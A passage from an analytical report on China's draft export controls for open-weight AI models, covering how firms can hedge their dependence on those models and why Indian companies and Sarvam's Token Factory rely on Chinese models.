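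This argument is weaker for the largest models. Nolan wrote in August that American open releases had generally not matched Kimi K3's size or its popularity with developers. Most of this year's American releases above 100 billion parameters are also adaptations of Chinese models, according to The AI Wire. A company that switched to one of those would lose its source of improvements at the same time as companies using the Chinese models directly.

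A replacement also needs a suitable licence. GPT-OSS and Ai2's Olmo models use the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, as Qwen3 does. Meta's Llama licences are more restrictive, and the largest companies need Meta's permission to use the models. Anyone considering Ergo or Large 4 would need to check the terms, because a downloadable model can still come with limits on its use.

Replacing the Chinese models would therefore be fairly easy for companies that use small or mid-sized ones, and possible but costly for those that need the best open model for programming. A complete stop might also encourage Amazon, Mistral and others to spend more on open models, since they would gain millions of potential users. Or they might decide they no longer had to give anything away, because the cheap competition was gone.

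### How to prepare

The simplest precaution for a company using an open-weight model is to keep a copy. Kimi K3 takes up 1.56 terabytes, according to CloudRift's *The State of Open Coding AI Models in July 2026* (2026), so it fits on one ordinary 2-terabyte drive. The company should also save the licence, the settings and a working version of the software that runs the model, then check that the copy starts. Running K3 is much harder, because the weights alone need the memory of 12 Nvidia H200 chips.

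A copy of the weights protects a company if the download page disappears or its cloud host drops the model, but the model will still become outdated. A customer of a cloud host can also ask for a contract that requires, say, 12 months' notice before the host retires a model. Many customers would find this more useful than a copy of weights they can't afford to run.

To deal with ageing, a company has to be able to change models. In July, Gradient Flow advised readers whose products depend on a Chinese open model to keep a backup provider and avoid designs that work with only one model family. The Warsaw company could send all its requests through one piece of its own software, so that it could change models by changing a setting. It could also keep a few hundred old bugs with known solutions and test each promising new model on them. If Ergo fixed 68% and K3.1 Pro 75%, the company would know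 how much performance it would lose by switching before it had to switch.

The backup should come from outside China and shouldn't be adapted from a Chinese model. It would then also help if Washington restricted Chinese models before Beijing did. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the administration could sanction foreign models whose developers stole American technology, according to eWeek. Such sanctions might force an American company to stop using a Chinese model even while Beijing was still approving new releases.

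This preparation is worthwhile for most companies because it is cheap and makes it easier to switch to a better model from any country. It helps much less where no replacement is good enough. A small cloud host would still have nothing new to sell, and a safety group that needs to study the internals of the strongest models would have to wait until somebody publishes one.

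## Indian companies and their dependence on Chinese models

Indian companies want Chinese AI models because they are cheap, despite the two countries' disputed border and history of military standoffs. Running the weights in India lets a company use a model without sending its data to China. The draft would not restrict Chinese APIs but would require licences to export the weights of the largest and best models, so it would affect the kind of access that suits India best.

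In *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, published in Business Standard on 19 October 2026, Harsh Shivam wrote that Indian businesses using models from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba could face uncertainty over future releases, overseas deployment and commercial use. The article's description of the draft comes from the Associated Press, the South China Morning Post and Reuters, but the judgement about India is Shivam's own.

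The worry about future releases is the best founded, because the successors to both companies' flagship models would probably need a licence. Overseas deployment matters mainly to Indian companies that want a Chinese developer to install a restricted model for them. Commercial use depends mostly on the developer's terms, which the draft doesn't change.

### Documented use and claims of wider use

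Schmooze, an Indian dating app, uses Alibaba's Qwen models. Its founder, Vidya Madhavan, told Nikkei Asia in July that Schmooze starts with products from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to learn what good results look like, then tries to get the same results at lower cost by tuning open models. KrASIA republished the article as *Indian companies look to Chinese LLMs as AI costs bite*.

Evidence of wider use is mostly second-hand. Puneet Kumar, who runs Mirae Asset's venture investments in India, told Nikkei Asia that several consumer start-ups he had met since mid-2025, which he did not name, used Chinese open-weight models and cut their costs by an "order of magnitude". Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, said that start-ups and developers were adopting the models first while larger firms were still deciding. The large Indian companies named in the Nikkei article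 had bought American AI. Air India and the payments company Razorpay were customers of Anthropic, and Tata Consultancy Services was a client of OpenAI.

The price difference is easier to check. Suppose a start-up's app reads a billion tokens a month and writes 200 million. At the prices KrASIA gives, OpenAI's GPT 5.5 series would cost the start-up at least $11,000 a month. DeepSeek's models, which Microsoft runs in southern India, would cost between about $290 and $2,820. Kumar's estimate of an order-of-magnitude difference is therefore plausible for simple tasks, but a company that needs the strongest DeepSeek model might save only about three-quarters.

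There is less evidence that Indian companies choose Chinese weights to adapt them to Indian languages. A company could train Qwen further on Tamil or Marathi text, but Madhavan's reasons were that the models saved money and performed well enough.

### Why Indian companies want the weights

In June 2020, after soldiers died in a clash in the Himalayas, India banned 59 Chinese apps, including TikTok. It also tightened rules on Chinese investment that year and eased them only in March 2026. In late January 2025, the finance ministry told its staff not to use ChatGPT or DeepSeek on office devices. That week, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said India would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers. Officials were wary of sending data to foreign services but willing to use Chinese weights in India.

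Hosting a Chinese model in India keeps the data there but doesn't change how the model was trained. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, warned that governments adapting Chinese AI tools may also spread the controls built into them. A model trained to follow Beijing's line on the Himalayan border will still follow it in a Mumbai data centre unless someone retrains it. Narendran also worried about malware hidden in the files companies download.

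An Indian company has five main ways to use a capable model:

| Route | Where the data goes | Who could cut off access | What the draft would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese developer's API | Usually China | The developer, Beijing or New Delhi | Nothing |
| Chinese weights on an American cloud in India | India | The cloud company, Washington or New Delhi | Licences for some future models |
| Chinese weights on an Indian host | India | The host or New Delhi | Licences for some future models |
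| American developer's API | Wherever the contract allows | The developer, Washington or New Delhi | Nothing |
| Indian weights on an Indian host | India | The host or New Delhi | Nothing |

Running a Chinese model's weights on an Indian host is the safest way to use it today, though the host still depends on China for the next version.

### The shock from Washington

The United States has done more than China to prompt India's recent push for independence in AI. In June 2026, after the US government cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's IT ministry, discussed the problem in Washington. India wanted to build models such as Claude into its digital infrastructure and sought assurances against "abrupt AI technology cutoffs", according to ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026).

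Gupta reported in *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (2026) that access to Fable 5 resumed on 1 July, but Mythos 5 remained limited to the original members of Anthropic's trusted-partner programme. Krishnan said the ministry couldn't wait until it joined the programme, and was testing critical code with other models that were 60–70% as capable as Mythos. Gupta doesn't name those models, so this isn't evidence that the Indian government relies on Chinese ones.

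Gupta wrote that companies responded by increasingly evaluating two Chinese open-weight models, Qwen and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which they could run more cheaply in India and fine-tune freely. Jaspreet Bindra, co-founder of AI&Beyond, warned that Washington might still read widespread use of these models as a geopolitical signal. Experts also expected companies to be slow to return to American models, because they would have to repeat performance tests, retraining and regulatory certification. The same work would make it hard to leave Chinese models later.

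A Hindustan Times opinion piece, republished by ChinaTechNews as *Let’s make China work for us, securely* (2026), made the strongest case for using Chinese open-weight models. When an Indian bank uses Claude or ChatGPT, a company under American jurisdiction processes every query. Running an open model on Indian hardware avoids that dependence, so the piece argued that the cheaper Chinese option "might be the more sovereign one".

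That argument works well for a model the bank already has, but less well for its successors. It also does not cover the rest of the system. An analyst quoted in Business Today's *India's AI dream runs on a stack it does not control* (2026) said that once a team builds deeply around one software ecosystem, replacing it becomes "slow, costly and operationally risky".

### Sarvam and its Chinese models

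On 16 November, a month after the draft came out, the Bengaluru start-up Sarvam launched Token Factory, a service that runs AI models on chips in India. Sarvam is the best-known company in the IndiaAI Mission, the government programme that helps Indian companies develop their own models. But six of Token Factory's eight models were Chinese and only one was Sarvam's own, according to *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models* (Bordoloi, 2026).

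Sarvam's catalogue includes Kimi K3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.3 and Google's Gemma, according to Business Standard's *Explained* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro would meet the draft's tests for export controls, and DeepSeek V4 Pro probably would too, but Sarvam can keep running both because their weights are already public.

Sarvam said it was already serving more than 450 billion tokens a day on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, according to *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026), a Bloomberg article published in Business Standard. That is about 3.2 trillion tokens a week, equal to 1.5% of OpenRouter's total traffic in November. It is the largest specific figure for an Indian company's use of a Chinese model, but it is self-reported and doesn't show which industries the customers are in. The successors to a "Flash" model may also never need a licence.

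The launch caused anger online. Bordoloi, who was broadly sympathetic to Sarvam, thought the critics had a point about public money going into chips that mainly host Chinese models. The founders replied that private investors had paid for all the chips behind Token Factory. On 25 November Krishnan said the government had found no misuse of its support, according to webindia123's *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row* (2026). The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala reported that the government distinguished its aid for developing Indian models from the company's commercial services.

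So the ministry didn't object to an Indian company selling Chinese models, despite an obvious opportunity to do so. But the government might not accept them everywhere. On 9 November, Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reported that the government might ask critical sectors such as defence and aerospace to prefer Indian models and avoid foreign companies' frontier systems. Such a policy would apply to American models as well as Chinese ones.

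Sarvam's founders see no contradiction in the business. Pratyush Kumar said that selling tokens helps cover the high cost of building models. Vivek Raghavan said that local hosting lets Indians pay for AI without also giving up their data. The day after the launch, Raghavan warned in Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) against depending on foreign models. Token Factory reduces India's dependence on foreign servers, but for now it gives customers more reason to want DeepSeek's next model.

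### The models India has built

According to *A challenging road ahead for India's DeepSeek moment in AI development* (Shinde), Vaishnaw promised in early 2025 that India would have several foundation models of its own within eight to ten months. By late 2026 the most prominent was Sarvam 105B, a language model with 105 billion parameters. Sarvam trains its models from scratch in India, according to *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* (Dhruvaraj, 2026). An earlier one, Sarvam-M, however, was adapted from a model by the French company Mistral.

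The IndiaAI Mission has also supported Varya, a video model with 14 billion parameters from the start-up Avataar.ai. In The Pioneer's *India won’t be second to anybody in developing AI models* (2026), Avataar's chief executive said that Varya generates a video in four steps instead of the usual 50, and makes 211 seconds of video for 100 rupees (about a dollar). Developers often reduce the number of steps by distilling an existing model. The article calls Varya indigenous but doesn't explain whether Avataar started from somebody else's weights, so it is unclear whether Varya is based on a Chinese or other foreign model.

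These models don't yet replace the best Chinese ones. Kimi K3 has about 27 times as many parameters as Sarvam 105B. A larger model isn't necessarily better, but the research firm Bernstein concluded in June that India had no globally competitive language model, according to China Money Network's *China’s Low-Cost AI Push Challenges India’s Dependence on Foreign Models* (2026). Bernstein advised India to build models for fields such as healthcare and finance, where Indian companies have data that others lack. Raghavan likewise stresses Indian languages and AI that people can speak to. A model that handles spoken Marathi well could be more useful to a rural bank than one that is better at programming.

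Money is a large part of the problem. India earmarked about 104 billion rupees ($1.1 billion) for AI over five years but, according to KrASIA, spent only about 4 billion ($42 million) in the two years to March 2026, out of 25.5 billion allocated. Officials blamed delays in getting chips and said spending would rise. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) cites an estimate that training one frontier open-weight model costs around $200 million, about five times what India spent in those two years.

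In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan blame policy more than Sarvam, arguing that India has backed selected companies without building the wider industry those companies need. If they are right, more subsidised chips for a few start-ups won't be enough to end India's dependence on Chinese models.

### What the draft adds

The draft doesn't seem to have changed Indian companies' choices so far. Sarvam launched Token Factory after Beijing had published the thresholds, and included a model that exceeds them. Its customers can switch models fairly easily because they reach all of them through one API. A company like Schmooze, which has tuned Qwen for its own product, would have to do more work to switch.

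Chinese models may change even if Beijing approves every release. New models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have weaker offensive hacking abilities and stronger defensive features, according to Business Standard's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (2026). The timing suggests that the draft contributed, though the labs may have had other reasons. Most Indian businesses would lose nothing by this, but Indian security teams that test their own systems by attacking them might find the new models less useful.

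Kotasthane and colleagues published a paper through the Indian think tank Takshashila ten weeks before the draft. They expected Beijing to start restricting models gradually in late 2028, and thought it might require licences for models above a size or capability threshold. The draft includes such thresholds two years earlier than they expected, but it is milder than their forecast because open releases would get licences automatically.

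They thought an early restriction would be a mistake for Beijing, because users not yet tied to Chinese cloud services would leave. In their view, Beijing would gain little leverage if other countries' labs caught up within a few months, but real bargaining power over developing countries if catching up took 12 to 18 months. They advised India to keep using several countries' models and build its own strength in selected areas, such as applications and fine-tuning for particular fields. The draft makes this good advice slightly more urgent.

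India would be more exposed if Chinese labs replaced open releases with private licences, since Beijing could then single out Indian buyers. If Sarvam had to buy the next Kimi model under a private contract, a new border clash could delay the licence.
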